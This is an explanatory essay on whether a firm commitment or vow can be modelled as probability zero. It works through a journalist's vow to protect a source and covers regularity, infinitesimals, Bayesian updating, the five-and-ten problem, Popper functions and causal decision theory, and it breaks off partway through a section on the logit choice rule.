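# Can a firm commitment be modelled as probability zero? Vows and the prediction of behaviour

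## What does it mean to say that an agent will never do something?

An agent, as philosophers and economists use the word, is anyone who can choose between courses of action. A commitment is a stance that an agent takes in advance and will treat as fixing what she does later. People commit themselves to diets, marriages, religious orders and professional codes, and many of these are commitments never to do something. For example, a doctor may commit never to repeat what a patient tells her, and a recovering drinker may commit never to touch alcohol again.

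Decision theory studies how agents should choose when they are unsure what will happen, and game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Writers in both fields describe expected behaviour with probabilities, which are numbers from 0 to 1. A probability of 1 stands for certainty that something will happen and 0 for certainty that it will not, although an event with probability zero is not always impossible. People who firmly refuse ever to do something can mean several things by "I will never do it". Zero looks like the obvious probability for the act, but whether it is the right one depends in part on which meaning they intend.

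Suppose an official in a government ministry gives Ana, a journalist, documents that show fraud, and she vows to him that she will never name him as her source. She has no reason to name him that day. Later, a businessman may offer her a bribe for the name, a court may order her to disclose it, the official may consent to being named, or she may learn of a threat to someone's life that she can avert only by giving the name. Ana said "never" without mentioning any of these cases.

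### Intention, prediction and refusal

Ana is most naturally understood as stating an intention to keep the name to herself. An intention is more than a desire that outweighs the others, because it includes an element of commitment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains with reference to the philosopher Michael Bratman. A person can have an intention long before she acts on it.

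Ana could also use the same words to make a prediction. Perhaps she has kept secrets for twenty years, under a good deal of pressure, and concludes from her record that she will keep this one. Grammar does not separate the two uses. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* illustrates this with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam", which a student might offer as a gloomy forecast or as the announcement of a plan. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, looked for the difference in the justification that a speaker would give. Suppose someone asks Ana why she will never name the official. If she replies that he trusted her, or that sources stop talking to reporters who give them up, she is giving reasons for keeping silent, and her sentence expressed an intention. If she replies that she has never yet given up a source, she is giving evidence about what will happen,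 and her sentence was an estimate of the future. (Anscombe herself stretches the word "prediction" to cover intentions and even orders; most writers keep it for the estimate.)

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question a person answers in each case. A player may expect to lose a match because she predicts that her opponent, who is better, will win, or because she has decided to throw it. She answers the question of whether she will lose when she predicts, and of whether to lose when she decides, and different reasons bear on each question.

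The two answers can differ. Anscombe considers cases in which "I am not going to" expresses an intention while "I am going to" expresses a belief, and one person might say both. Before a long interrogation, Ana could say that she is not going to name the official, because she intends not to, and also that she is going to name him, because she knows how few people hold out. The two statements do not flatly contradict each other, since they answer different questions, but saying both is uncomfortable. The philosopher Paul Grice noticed the same discomfort in the milder statement "I intend to do it, but I might not do it".

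Philosophers dispute why it is uncomfortable. On one account, intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, so every sincere statement of intention includes a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes examples that opponents use against this account. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet. A forgetful person can intend to post her bills on the way to work without believing that she will. Defenders of the account reply that such people intend only to try, or that intention brings some increase in confidence but not necessarily full belief. How much Ana's announcement tells others about her own expectations depends on which side is right.

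Intention and prediction also differ in what has gone wrong if Ana names the official a year later. If she had made a forecast, it was mistaken. If she had stated an intention, either she lied about it or she did intend to keep silent and failed to do so. If she failed, Anscombe would say the mistake was in her performance, not her judgment.

Ana may mean something stronger than either. She may mean that she would not even consider naming the official. On this reading, she does not compare the businessman's offer with the value of her word at all. People describe this attitude with "can't" and "couldn't" more often than with "won't". Williams (2010), in *Moral incapacity*, examines what we mean when we say of someone, usually as praise, that he could not act in a certain way. He is interested in incapacities that express the person's moral life.

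Ana is able to pronounce the official's name, so her "cannot" needs explaining. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* asks whether Martin Luther was reporting a genuine incapacity when he claimed that he could do no other. Williams uses deliberation to distinguish moral from psychological incapacity. Roughly, a man with a phobia of lifts cannot step into one whatever he concludes about whether he should, whereas Ana's "I can't" depends on how she would think about betraying someone who trusted her. More recently, *Knowledge of Moral Incapacity* (2023) has argued that such limits have their source in reason itself, and that a person's reflective commitments help to explain how she knows of them. A sceptic will say that Ana has merely described a very firm choice in dramatic language. Even if that is right, her description is informative, because never weighing an act is different from weighing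 it and rejecting it.

### Commitments, vows and promises

One way to measure a commitment's strength is to ask what would count as a good excuse for dropping it. Liberman's *On the Rationality of Vow-Making* compares intentions, resolutions and vows in this way. Someone who intends to go to a concert tonight may change her mind because she feels tired. Someone who has resolved to give up alcohol for a month, for her health, should not give way just because a friend pours an excellent wine, but she may do so at a party where refusing the champagne would deeply offend her friend's mother. If she had vowed to abstain, even the mother's feelings would not excuse her.

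Liberman therefore explicitly stipulates that a vow is a resolution with no excusing conditions except accident and sheer impossibility. In the looser, ordinary sense, a vow is a commitment that a person states as binding and intends to last, whether she makes it to herself, to another person or to God. This ordinary sense leaves open whether a vow like Ana's really admits no exceptions, and each of her four circumstances raises that question in a different way.

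In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) formally specify an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which the agent can drop it. They intended their principles as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action.

In the religious history of the word, the emphasis is instead on who receives the vow. Thomas Aquinas held that a vow is a promise made to God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), he thought a vow requires deliberation, a purpose of the will, and a promise, which completes the vow. He thought that speaking it aloud and having witnesses only confirm it.

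A promise is a commitment that one person makes to another, who can usually release the promisor from it. Unlike a statement of intention, it gives the other person what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described as a temporary authority over the promisor's will in some specific matter. David Owens, quoted in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* (Molina, 2023), uses the example of a lift home. If I predict that I will drive you home, or tell you that I intend to, I only give you information about what I will do, whereas if I promise, you decide whether I have to.

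Liberman illustrates the same difference with Alma, a graduate student who is tempted to leave her course before her qualifying exam. In one version, she and her friend Bart have promised each other to stay, and if she quits she wrongs him. In the other, she has only vowed privately to stay. If she quits, others may think her imprudent or weak-willed, but she has wronged nobody.

Ana made her vow to the official, so it is also a promise. He can demand that she keep it and blame her if she does not. If she had sworn it only to herself, he could still hope for her silence and estimate how likely it was, but he would have no promise to hold her to. Even if he comes to think that she will probably talk, she owes him her silence just as much as before.

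Philosophers of promising sometimes use "commitment" more narrowly than is usual in discussions of choice and action. Molina reserves the word for an obligation to another person that either party can end, such as sexual fidelity between partners. Ana's undertaking is a commitment in the broad sense, but not in Molina's if only the official can release her from it.

### The agent's view and the observer's view

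Ana's editor, the prosecutor and the official all have an interest in what she will do, but as observers they can ask only whether she will name the source. Ana can also ask whether to name him, and on Hieronymi's account nobody else can ask that question in her place. Her editor may advise her or plead with her, but cannot decide for her.

Agents decide what to do, but they also predict their own behaviour, as observers do. A tradition going back to Kant treats deciding and predicting as separate standpoints that a person cannot properly occupy at once. Hieronymi thinks the metaphor of standpoints confuses matters, because sensible decisions often draw on predictions about oneself, such as whether one is likely to forget a password. Ana might decline to learn the official's home address because she could one day let it slip.

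An agent's uncertainty about her own future acts is unlike her uncertainty about other things. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler imagine a runner who wants to enter a marathon that allots places by lottery. She has an 80% chance of getting a place. If she gets one and nothing outside her control stops her, the chance that she will run is also 80%. A well-informed bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But the two chances differ for the runner, because she has no control over the draw, while running is up to her. She can decide to run on the condition that she wins a place, but it would make little sense to decide to run on the condition that she runs.

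Hansson (2017), in *Uncertainty and Control*, calls the two sorts of doubt epistemic and agentive uncertainty. The first comes from a lack of knowledge, and the second from not yet having made full use of one's power to decide. The prosecutor's doubt about Ana is epistemic, but Ana's own doubt is harder to classify. Hansson points out that it may be difficult to tell which kind an agent faces when it is unclear whether she now controls her future actions. A vow puts Ana in roughly that position, because she is trying to settle today what she will do in a courtroom next year, when she may be frightened or may see the matter differently.

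### Credence, chance and conditional probability

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. If the prosecutor has a credence of 0.3 that Ana will talk, he thinks she probably won't. Another prosecutor with different information may have a different credence without either of them making a mistake.

An objective chance is a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes. If the marathon lottery has 80 places for 100 entrants and the draw is fair, each entrant has a chance of 0.8, including the entrant who feels sure that she will lose. The philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle connects chance to credence. Roughly, someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no better information about the outcome, should set her credence equal to that chance. Ana's case has no draw, and it is debatable whether a free choice has an objective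 chance before the agent makes it, so the numbers that observers assign to her are in the first place credences.

Much of the interest lies in how those numbers change with the circumstances, and for that we need conditional probability. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that A happens on the supposition that B does:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The formula applies only when P(B) is above zero, because division by zero is undefined. Multiplying both sides by P(B) gives P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). If we assume that nothing external stops the runner, the probability of both getting a place and running is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

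Suppose Ana has a colleague, Ben, who has made the same vow to a source of his own, and that only a court order could make either of them talk. Ana covers corruption. An observer gives a probability of 0.5 to a court ordering her to disclose her source, and 0.01 to the court doing so and Ana complying. Given an order, the probability that she talks is therefore 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. Ben writes about gardening. The observer gives a probability of only 0.01 to a court ordering him to disclose his source, but is certain that he would comply, so his conditional probability is 1. The overall probability of naming a source is 0.01 for both of them, although Ana is steadfast and Ben is merely unlikely to be asked. An observer who wants to know how firm a vow is should therefore look at the probabilities conditional on the situations that would test it.

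The observer must also say whether the probability is that of the refused act or of a breach. The refused act is the act the commitment rules out, here naming the official. A breach is doing that act in circumstances the commitment covers. If the official consents and Ana then prints his name, she has done what she said she would never do, but she may well not have broken her commitment. The probability that Ana names her source can therefore be high even when the probability that she breaks her commitment is low.

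The example raises two questions. What probability should an observer give to Ana naming the official, today and after learning of a bribe, a court order, the official's consent or a threat to someone's life? And can Ana give it a probability herself, when she is the one who will decide?

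## What follows if a breach is given probability zero?

Suppose the official trusts Ana completely and assigns probability zero to a breach, which here means her naming him without his consent. He may also think that a breach cannot happen, but assigning it probability zero does not commit him to that, because in standard probability theory many events with probability zero can happen, and some do happen.

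### Possible events with probability zero

Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, asks how probable it is that a perfectly sharp dart, equally likely to land anywhere on a board, lands exactly on the vertical line that divides the board in half. The dart has a probability of 1/100 of landing in a strip around the line that is one-hundredth as wide as the board. The line lies inside the strip, so its probability must be lower. The same reasoning applies to a strip one-millionth as wide, and to any narrower strip. Every positive number is therefore too high, and if probabilities are ordinary real numbers, the line has probability zero. But the dart has to land somewhere, and it could land on the line.

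Endless coin tossing is another case in which an event with probability zero is possible. The probability that a fair coin lands heads on its first n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, which is below one in a million after twenty tosses. An unending run of heads must be less probable than 1/2ⁿ for every n, so its probability is zero, but it is as possible as any other unending sequence.

Some philosophers reply that the run has an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson showed that some number systems, the hyperreals, contain such quantities and otherwise behave much like the real numbers. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms later proposed using hyperreals for credences.

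The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not help with the coin. In Easwaran's presentation of his argument, there are two fair coins and each is tossed once a second for ever, the first coin from second 1 and the other from second 2. Let A₁ be the event that the first coin always lands heads, A₂ the event that it lands heads on every toss after its first, and B₁ the event that the other coin always lands heads. A₁ and B₁ are runs of the same kind that start a second apart, so they seem equally probable. B₁ and A₂ cover exactly the same seconds, so they seem equally probable too. But A₁ needs one more head than A₂, which makes it half as probable. Putting these together:

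P(A₁) = P(B₁) = P(A₂) = 2 × P(A₁)

Zero is the only number equal to its own double, and this is as true of the hyperreals as of the real numbers.

Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, rejects the premise that two runs with the same structure must have the same probability. Easwaran accepts that all three events have probability zero, but he still thinks A₂ is more likely than A₁, since A₂ happens whenever A₁ does and in other cases too. If he is right, a single number does not fully represent how likely a person takes an event to be.

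Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, makes a related distinction between absolute certainty and "almost" certainty. If a person is absolutely certain of something, its opposite is no longer a serious possibility for her. But she may also give probability 1 to something without ruling out its opposite. For example, the proportion of heads in endless tosses of a fair coin settles at one half with probability 1, and yet it might not settle there. In Levi's view, a person who is choosing among several acts must treat each of them as a serious possibility, but this alone does not prevent an act from having probability zero. (He has a separate argument that she should not assign probabilities to those acts at all.)

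If the official gives a breach probability zero, he could therefore have either of two attitudes. He may be as certain that Ana will keep silent as he is that she is a journalist, and so not consider a breach at all. Or he may accept that she could name him but give that possibility no weight.

### Should everything possible have a positive probability?

Regularity is the principle that whatever is possible has a probability above zero. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek lists Rudolf Carnap, Harold Jeffreys and Lewis among the many who have proposed versions of it, though he disagrees with them. The versions differ over what counts as possible. In Easwaran's version, a rational person gives credence zero only to what she has already ruled out, so the official would violate regularity if he accepted that Ana could name him and still put the probability at zero.

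One argument for regularity concerns betting. People often take the fair price of a bet to be the stake multiplied by one's credence of winning. At credence zero, the official should then think it fair to give a colleague a free ticket that pays €1 if Ana names him. He could lose a euro this way but could not gain one. Skyrms thought that no sensible person would consider this fair. Easwaran replies that a credence settles only whether to buy at prices below the calculated one and sell at prices above it. At exactly the calculated price, the credence leaves the choice open, and the official can decline because he could lose but could not win.

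Easwaran's reply deals with the free ticket, but the official would still sell a ticket for one cent whatever it paid out. If his credence were 1 in 10,000, one cent would be the fair price for a ticket that pays €100. At zero, he would gladly sell a ticket that pays €10,000 for one cent. Williamson gave the extreme example of a person who takes a penny for a bet on which he is tortured if he is wrong. Easwaran objects that this example would count equally against credences just short of certainty, and that people do not judge extreme stakes by expected value alone. That seems fair, but the problem with the €10,000 ticket does not depend on extreme stakes.

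Another argument is that zero should mean the lowest possible degree of belief. If the official gives the same zero to "Ana names me" and to "Ana both names me and does not", he seems to treat a betrayal as no more likely than a contradiction. Easwaran answers that probabilities only partly describe someone's beliefs. A full description also specifies which possibilities the person has left open, and these can include the betrayal but never the contradiction.

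Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, objects that ordinary learning produces zeros. Before a die is rolled, the probability of an even number is 1/2. Anyone who then learns that it landed on an odd number, and updates in the standard way, lowers that probability to zero. An even number is still logically possible, so a regularity principle that covers every logical possibility would forbid the standard way of learning. Hájek adds that it would also imply that an all-knowing God is irrational. Easwaran's narrower version avoids the difficulty, because a person who has learned that the die landed odd no longer regards "even" as open.

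Mathematics limits how far infinitesimals can rescue regularity. Mancosu and Massas (2023), in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory*, quote Hájek's description of the debate as an arms race, in which critics propose ever larger sets of outcomes and defenders respond with ever richer systems of numbers. Thomas Hofweber replies that we don't need one number system for all purposes and can choose the numbers once we know which events we want to measure. Mancosu and Massas prove that if there are at least as many outcomes as available values, no regular measure can cover every set of those outcomes. A larger system of values can restore regularity for those outcomes, but the problem returns if the set of outcomes grows enough. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, doubts that science needs these richer number systems,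 and argues that a well-chosen classical measure keeps "enough" regularity for the cases that arise in practice.

### Acts are not points on a dartboard

The dart and coin examples both require infinitely many outcomes, and Hájek's proof shows why. In any set of mutually exclusive outcomes, at most two can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. If there are as many outcomes as points on a line, almost all of them therefore cannot have a positive real probability.

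Ana can name the official in court, refuse to answer, or perhaps leave the country before the hearing. An observer could give these few options probabilities of 0.0001, 0.99 and 0.0099, so none of them has to be zero. If we treated naming the official at each exact instant as a separate outcome, there would be infinitely many outcomes, and each might have probability zero. But the probability that she names the official at some instant could still be 0.3, just as the dart is certain to land somewhere although every point has probability zero.

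A zero for an act therefore needs a different justification. Hájek's die suggests one, since an observer can reach zero by learning something that excludes the act. But the official has learned only that Ana made a vow, and this is not the same as learning that she will keep it. Conditioning on the vow gives

P(breach | vow) = P(vow and breach) / P(vow)

which is zero only if he already gave zero to the combination of a vow like hers and a later breach. People break vows, so it is hard to see what evidence would support that.

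Ana's own character does not justify the zero either. Hájek argues that even a rational person should leave some room for not being rational, or for not remaining so until the moment of choice, because her evidence about herself is rarely conclusive. The same applies to Ana's steadfastness. An economist may still use a zero to keep a model simple, and Ana may use one to express that the matter is closed, but neither is then estimating how likely a breach is.

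### Learning from a zero

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when evidence comes in. For a breach B and evidence E, it is

P(B | E) = P(E | B) × P(B) / P(E)

Suppose Ana testifies at a closed hearing, and police search the official's flat the next morning. He thinks such a search has a probability of 0.5 if she named him and 0.0005 if she did not, so it is 1,000 times likelier after a breach. If he began with a probability of 1 in 10,000 for a breach, then

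P(E) = (0.5 × 0.0001) + (0.0005 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.00055

P(B | E) ≈ 0.00005 / 0.00055 ≈ 0.09

The search has raised his estimate from 0.01% to about 9%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 99%.

If he began with a probability of zero, the numerator is zero and so is the answer. Further searches would make no difference. He would have to suspect a colleague, a bugged telephone or a police mistake, however far-fetched, because evidence can only raise the probability of explanations that started above zero. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is the advice not to assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic does not settle. The name refers to a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

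Easwaran thinks the charge of stubbornness against zeros is weaker than it looks. The calculation above works because the search had a positive probability. If the evidence had probability zero, Bayes' rule would give 0/0, and with a broader notion of conditional probability the result could be anything from 0 to 1. A person can therefore come to believe something she gave probability zero if she learns something else she also gave probability zero. If she could never learn anything of that kind, it is hardly stubborn of her to keep giving it zero. He adds that infinitesimals have the same problem, because an infinitesimal probability multiplied by 1,000, or by a billion, is still infinitesimal.

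This is persuasive for the line on the dartboard, since no ordinary measurement could confirm that a dart had landed exactly there. It is less persuasive for Ana, because the official might see an authentic transcript in which she names him, which he would also have given probability zero. But breaches also leave indirect traces, such as police searches and awkward silences, which have probabilities above zero because they can happen for other reasons. An observer who starts by giving a breach probability zero will still give it zero after seeing any of these traces.

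Forecasters can also compare the two starting points with a scoring rule, which penalises a forecast according to what happens. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

| Probability given to a breach | Penalty if Ana keeps her vow | Penalty if she breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.0001 | about 9.2 |

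Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave each of 10,000 vows a 1 in 10,000 chance of breach would have a total penalty of about 1 if people kept them all. A forecaster who said zero every time would have no penalty, but a single breach would have made her penalty infinite. How much this matters depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is instead the square of the error, a breach adds 0.9998 to the first forecaster's total and 1 to the second's. The logarithmic rule suits people who want to keep learning from new evidence, because it severely penalises forecasts that Bayes' rule cannot correct.

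Levi would say that a person who is certain can still change her mind. On his account, a person's full beliefs fix what she treats as seriously possible, but she can revise them, and she justifies the revision as she would a decision, by showing that it serves the goals of her inquiry. Such a revision differs from Bayesian updating. Easwaran likewise suggests that giving up a certainty calls for the methods of belief revision developed by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Roughly, a person drops the belief that conflicts with the new information, keeps as many of her other beliefs as she can, and then accepts the new information.

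After the search, the official could therefore stop being certain of Ana, choose a new probability for a breach, and update from there. The reply is sound, but he must now decide how much evidence justifies reopening the question and what probability to use once it is open, which Bayes' rule would otherwise have settled for him. If he would reopen it after one suspicious search, he is behaving much like someone who began with a small positive probability, except that he has no rule for how small it should be. If he would reopen it only on seeing the transcript, he will ignore all the evidence that comes before it.

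### Choosing when one act has probability zero

Decision theorists use numbers called utilities to represent how good an outcome is for an agent. The expected utility of a choice is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In evidential decision theory, an agent who is considering an act B uses probabilities conditional on her doing B:

E(U | B) = sum over outcomes o of P(o | B) × U(o)

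If P(B) = 0, every conditional probability in the sum is 0/0 under the ratio formula, so B's expected utility is undefined. If Ana is certain that she will not name the official, she cannot calculate that naming him would be worse than keeping silent, even if it obviously would be.

*Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* (Pruss, 2026) shows that perfect rationality alone leads to the same result. A perfectly rational agent compares E(U | A) with E(U | B) and does whichever act has the higher value. If that is A, she has no chance of doing B, so P(B) = 0 and E(U | B) is undefined. She therefore could not have made the comparison that led her to choose A.

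Pruss first thought that real people are not perfectly rational and always have some chance of choosing the worse act by mistake, which keeps P(B) above zero. He then considers a choice between a donut and a year of torture. Though imperfect, he thinks he might reasonably put his chance of choosing the torture at zero. If so, the torture has no defined expected utility, and it is unclear why taking the donut is rational. He is undecided about how good this objection is.

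His other worry is about a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good. On the usual interpretation, if information is free and certain independence conditions hold, a perfectly rational agent does at least as well on average by choosing with more information as with less. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that the official's documents are genuine. Publishing genuine documents is worth 10 to her, publishing forgeries is worth −20, and not publishing is worth 0. If she has to decide now, publishing has an expected value of (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 20) = 1, so she publishes. If an expert can first tell her for certain whether the documents are genuine, she will publish only genuine ones, and her expected value rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7.

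The theorem fails for imperfect agents. If Ana panics at expert reports and does the opposite of what they support, she would do better without one. We therefore have to assume that Ana is perfectly rational to say that information helps. But a perfectly rational Ana who learns that the documents are forgeries is certain not to publish them, so the −20 on which she based her decision is an expectation conditional on an act with probability zero. Pruss accepts that the theorem is still true as mathematics. The difficulty is in applying it to an agent who is certain to maximise expected utility. He thinks we could probably extend it to a series of agents who approach perfect rationality, but would prefer not to need them.

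### The five-and-ten problem

In the five-and-ten problem, an undefined value leads to a bad choice. The problem comes from agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents, including artificial ones. A computer program has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code, and it decides by looking for proofs about what it would receive for each choice. It should take the $10 note, but it may take the $5 note.

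*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post by a writer who doubts the argument, sets out the proof that is supposed to lead to that conclusion. The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true", then the system can prove the statement itself. The proof applies the theorem to the statement S, "if the program takes $5 it receives $5, and if it takes $10 it receives nothing".

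1. If the program finds a proof of S, it will take $5, because S makes $5 look like the better choice.
2. Suppose it does find one. It takes $5 and receives $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take $10. In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Hence, if S is provable, S is true, and the program can work this out from its own code.
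5. By Löb's theorem, the program can prove S.
6. It takes $5.

Whether a particular program would do this depends on details such as the order in which it searches for proofs, since it might find a better argument first. But if it does take $5, it has made no logical mistake. The statement about the $10 note was true, though only because the program never took the note.

The same problem arises for an agent who reasons with probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose she is certain that she will take $5. Her expected utility for taking $10 is then 0/0, which is undefined, so she can set it to zero without breaking any rule of probability. She then takes the $5, as she predicted, and never learns what she would have got by taking the $10. An agent who was certain of taking $10 would be equally consistent and would get twice as much money.

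Giving a breach probability zero is dangerous for people who make vows, because it can protect a foolish refusal as well as a wise one. A man who has vowed never to see a doctor, and is certain that he never will, could believe that any visit would kill him, and nothing he does will show that he is wrong. Ana may reply that the missing value does not trouble her, because she never meant to compare naming the official with anything. That would be a good answer if doing so is not among her options, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether her vow was sensible.

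### Leaving a small chance of the refused act

The simplest repair is to give every option a probability above zero. A designer could have the program pick a note at random once in every thousand choices, which researchers call exploration. The program would then sometimes take the $10 note and receive $10, so it could not keep expecting that note to be worth nothing.

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a decision problem in which exploration is not enough. The agent takes an exploratory action a small fraction of the time, and it makes an observation that may reveal whether it is exploring. If it ignores the observation, it can calculate a value for every action, but it loses any other information the observation contains. If it uses the observation and learns that it is not exploring, the actions it would reject have probability zero again. Exploration also fails in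 some problems where another party predicts the agent's choice but cannot tell when the agent is exploring.

In the discussion that follows, one participant calls exploration a hack, because good decisions should not require an agent to sometimes act by accident. He thinks agents are naturally uncertain anyway, since until they finish thinking they might still find a good argument for any option. Another participant points out that nearly all algorithms for choosing repeatedly among gambling machines with unknown payouts rely on exploration. The reply is that exploration helps in those problems because agents can use what they learn in early rounds in later ones. In a single choice, exploration serves only to make the calculation possible.

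Random action is particularly unsuitable for vows. If Ana had a random 1 in 1,000 chance of naming her source each time somebody asked, she would not be committed to never naming him, because the chance that she would have done so by the thousandth request is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Instead of randomising, she could admit, as Pruss first suggested, that there is a small chance she will go wrong. (Game theorists call such errors trembles.) This makes E(U | B) defined, but its value may be misleading, because it depends less on the size of that chance than on the situations that make it up. Suppose Ana's credence that she will name the official is 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from cases where kidnappers torture her until she talks. Conditional on her naming him, she has probably been tortured, so naming him has a terrible expected utility. She can't infer from this what would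 happen if she calmly gave his name to a judge.

### Using a richer kind of probability

Hájek instead rejects the idea that conditional probability is a ratio. Suppose someone picks a point on the Earth's surface at random. Given that the point is on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the probability of picking a point on it is zero and the ratio formula gives no answer. He concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion, and that it must equal the ratio when the condition has a positive probability.

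Karl Popper's axioms treat P(A | B) as a basic quantity with a value for every B, and keep the multiplication rule P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A and B). When P(B) is zero, both sides are zero, so the rule allows P(A | B) to take any value. Functions that satisfy the axioms are called Popper functions.

With a Popper function, Ana can assign probability zero to naming the official and still evaluate it. Suppose she thinks that if she named him, he would have a 90% chance of going to prison, which has a utility of −100 for her, and a 10% chance of only losing his job, which has a utility of −20. Naming him then has an expected utility of (0.9 × −100) + (0.1 × −20) = −92. If keeping silent means a month in jail for her, with a utility of −30, she can explain why she prefers silence.

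This method has two limits. Under Popper's axioms, every statement has probability 1 given a contradiction, and Easwaran thinks it natural to extend this to anything a person has completely ruled out. If Ana has completely ruled out naming the official, then given that she names him, it is certain both that he goes to prison and that he does not. The method therefore works only if she gives the act probability zero but still treats it as a serious possibility, in Levi's sense. The axioms also do not determine which conditional probabilities are right. The agent who expects nothing from the $10 note can satisfy them with P(receives nothing | takes $10) = 1, so she also needs to know something about banknotes to reach the right value.

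Another option is to use lexicographic probabilities, where a person has a ranked list of probability functions and consults a lower one only when all those above it leave a tie. The official's first function might give a breach probability zero, while his second describes what would happen if there were one.

A second probability function helps with a general problem about zero probabilities that Vallentyne raises in *Standard decision theory corrected*. If there are infinitely many equally probable states of the world, each has probability zero. A prize of a million dollars in any of a thousand of those states then has an expected value of zero, the same as no prize, even though having the prize is better in some states and worse in none. The second function can break the tie in favour of the prize.

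The second function can only break ties. Suppose the official is choosing between two flats that are alike except that one is next door to a good lawyer. The first function ranks them equally, so he uses the second and takes the flat near the lawyer. But if that flat costs one euro more, the first function favours the cheaper one and he takes it, however badly he would need the lawyer after a breach. Infinitesimal probabilities give the same result, because avoiding an infinitesimal chance of any finite loss is worth less than a euro.

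Infinitesimals and Popper functions are not interchangeable. Vann McGee argued that the two approaches are equivalent, since every Popper function corresponds to some assignment of infinitesimals. Easwaran replies that many different assignments correspond to the same Popper function and, citing Joseph Halpern, adds that these assignments can lead an agent to make different choices.

The economist Peter Hammond derives a kind of expected utility that excludes zero probabilities. He starts from conditions for rational planning in decision trees, including a strict form of the "sure thing" principle. Roughly, this principle requires an agent to prefer a plan that is better in one state of the world and no worse in any other. An agent who gives that state zero probability might not prefer the plan. On this approach, if the official accepts that a breach could happen, he should have given it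 some positive probability from the start, and he might then find the lawyer worth a euro.

### Asking what the act would cause

Causal decision theory, the main rival to the evidential theory, does not use the probability of the act at all. An agent considers the ways the world might be that her choice cannot influence, and asks what the act would bring about in each of them:

V(B) = sum over states K of P(K) × U(what B would bring about in K)

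The relevant state in the five-and-ten problem is that both notes are on the table and the agent would keep whichever she picked up. Taking $10 is therefore worth 10 and taking $5 worth 5, even if she is certain she will take $5. Pruss can likewise evaluate the year of torture from what he knows about torture. Ana can ask what a judge and the ministry would do if she gave them the official's name, without supposing there is any chance she will.

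This is close to how people ordinarily reason about acts they would never perform, and it fits a firm vow best of the four repairs. But it is hard to say what to hold fixed. If Ana imagines naming the official, she might reason that she would only do so to save a life, so a life would probably be at stake. Causal decision theorists generally forbid this kind of reasoning from the act back to its causes. They would have her keep everything before the choice as she believes it to be and change only the choice. This avoids the mistake in the kidnapping example, where she took her own act as a sign that somebody had tortured her.

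The instruction is harder to follow for the program that knows its own code. Its choice follows mathematically from that code, so if it will take $5, supposing that the same code makes it take $10 means supposing something mathematically false. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* treats this as the problem of logical counterfactuals, which is how to assign probabilities while supposing something known to be false. Ana has an easier task, because she can imagine giving a different answer in court without imagining that the laws of arithmetic are different.

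## Is a refused act still one of the agent's options?

The repairs for zero probabilities all count naming the official as one of Ana's options, and differ only in how she should evaluate it. Ana may deny that it is an option. If a judge tells her to choose between naming the official and going to jail, she may answer that she has no choice to make, because she cannot name him.

Decision theorists usually describe a choice with a list of options and a utility for each, and Ana's refusal could change either. In a deletion model, naming the official is not on her list. In a penalty model, it is on the list, but its utility is much lower because it would break her word. In a ranking model, it is also on the list, but she ranks it below every alternative, whatever the bribe. In all three models, Ana keeps silent in front of this judge. The models differ on whether a large enough bribe would change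 her mind and on how she should plan if she might give in.

### A finite cost

Researchers who study choice often convert utilities into probabilities with the logit rule. For Ana's two options it is

P(Ana names him) = 1 / (1 + exp(λΔ))

Here Δ is the utility of silence minus the utility of naming him, λ measures how sensitive she is to that gap, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. We can derive the rule by supposing that Ana misjudges each option by a random amount and then does whichever looks better. If her errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the formula gives the probability that naming him looks better to her. When λ is zero, she ignores the gap and is as likely to talk as not. The larger λ is, the more reliably she does what she has most reason to do.

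| λΔ | Probability that Ana names the official |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | about 0.7% |
| 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 20 | about 2 in a billion |
| 50 | about 2 in 10²² |

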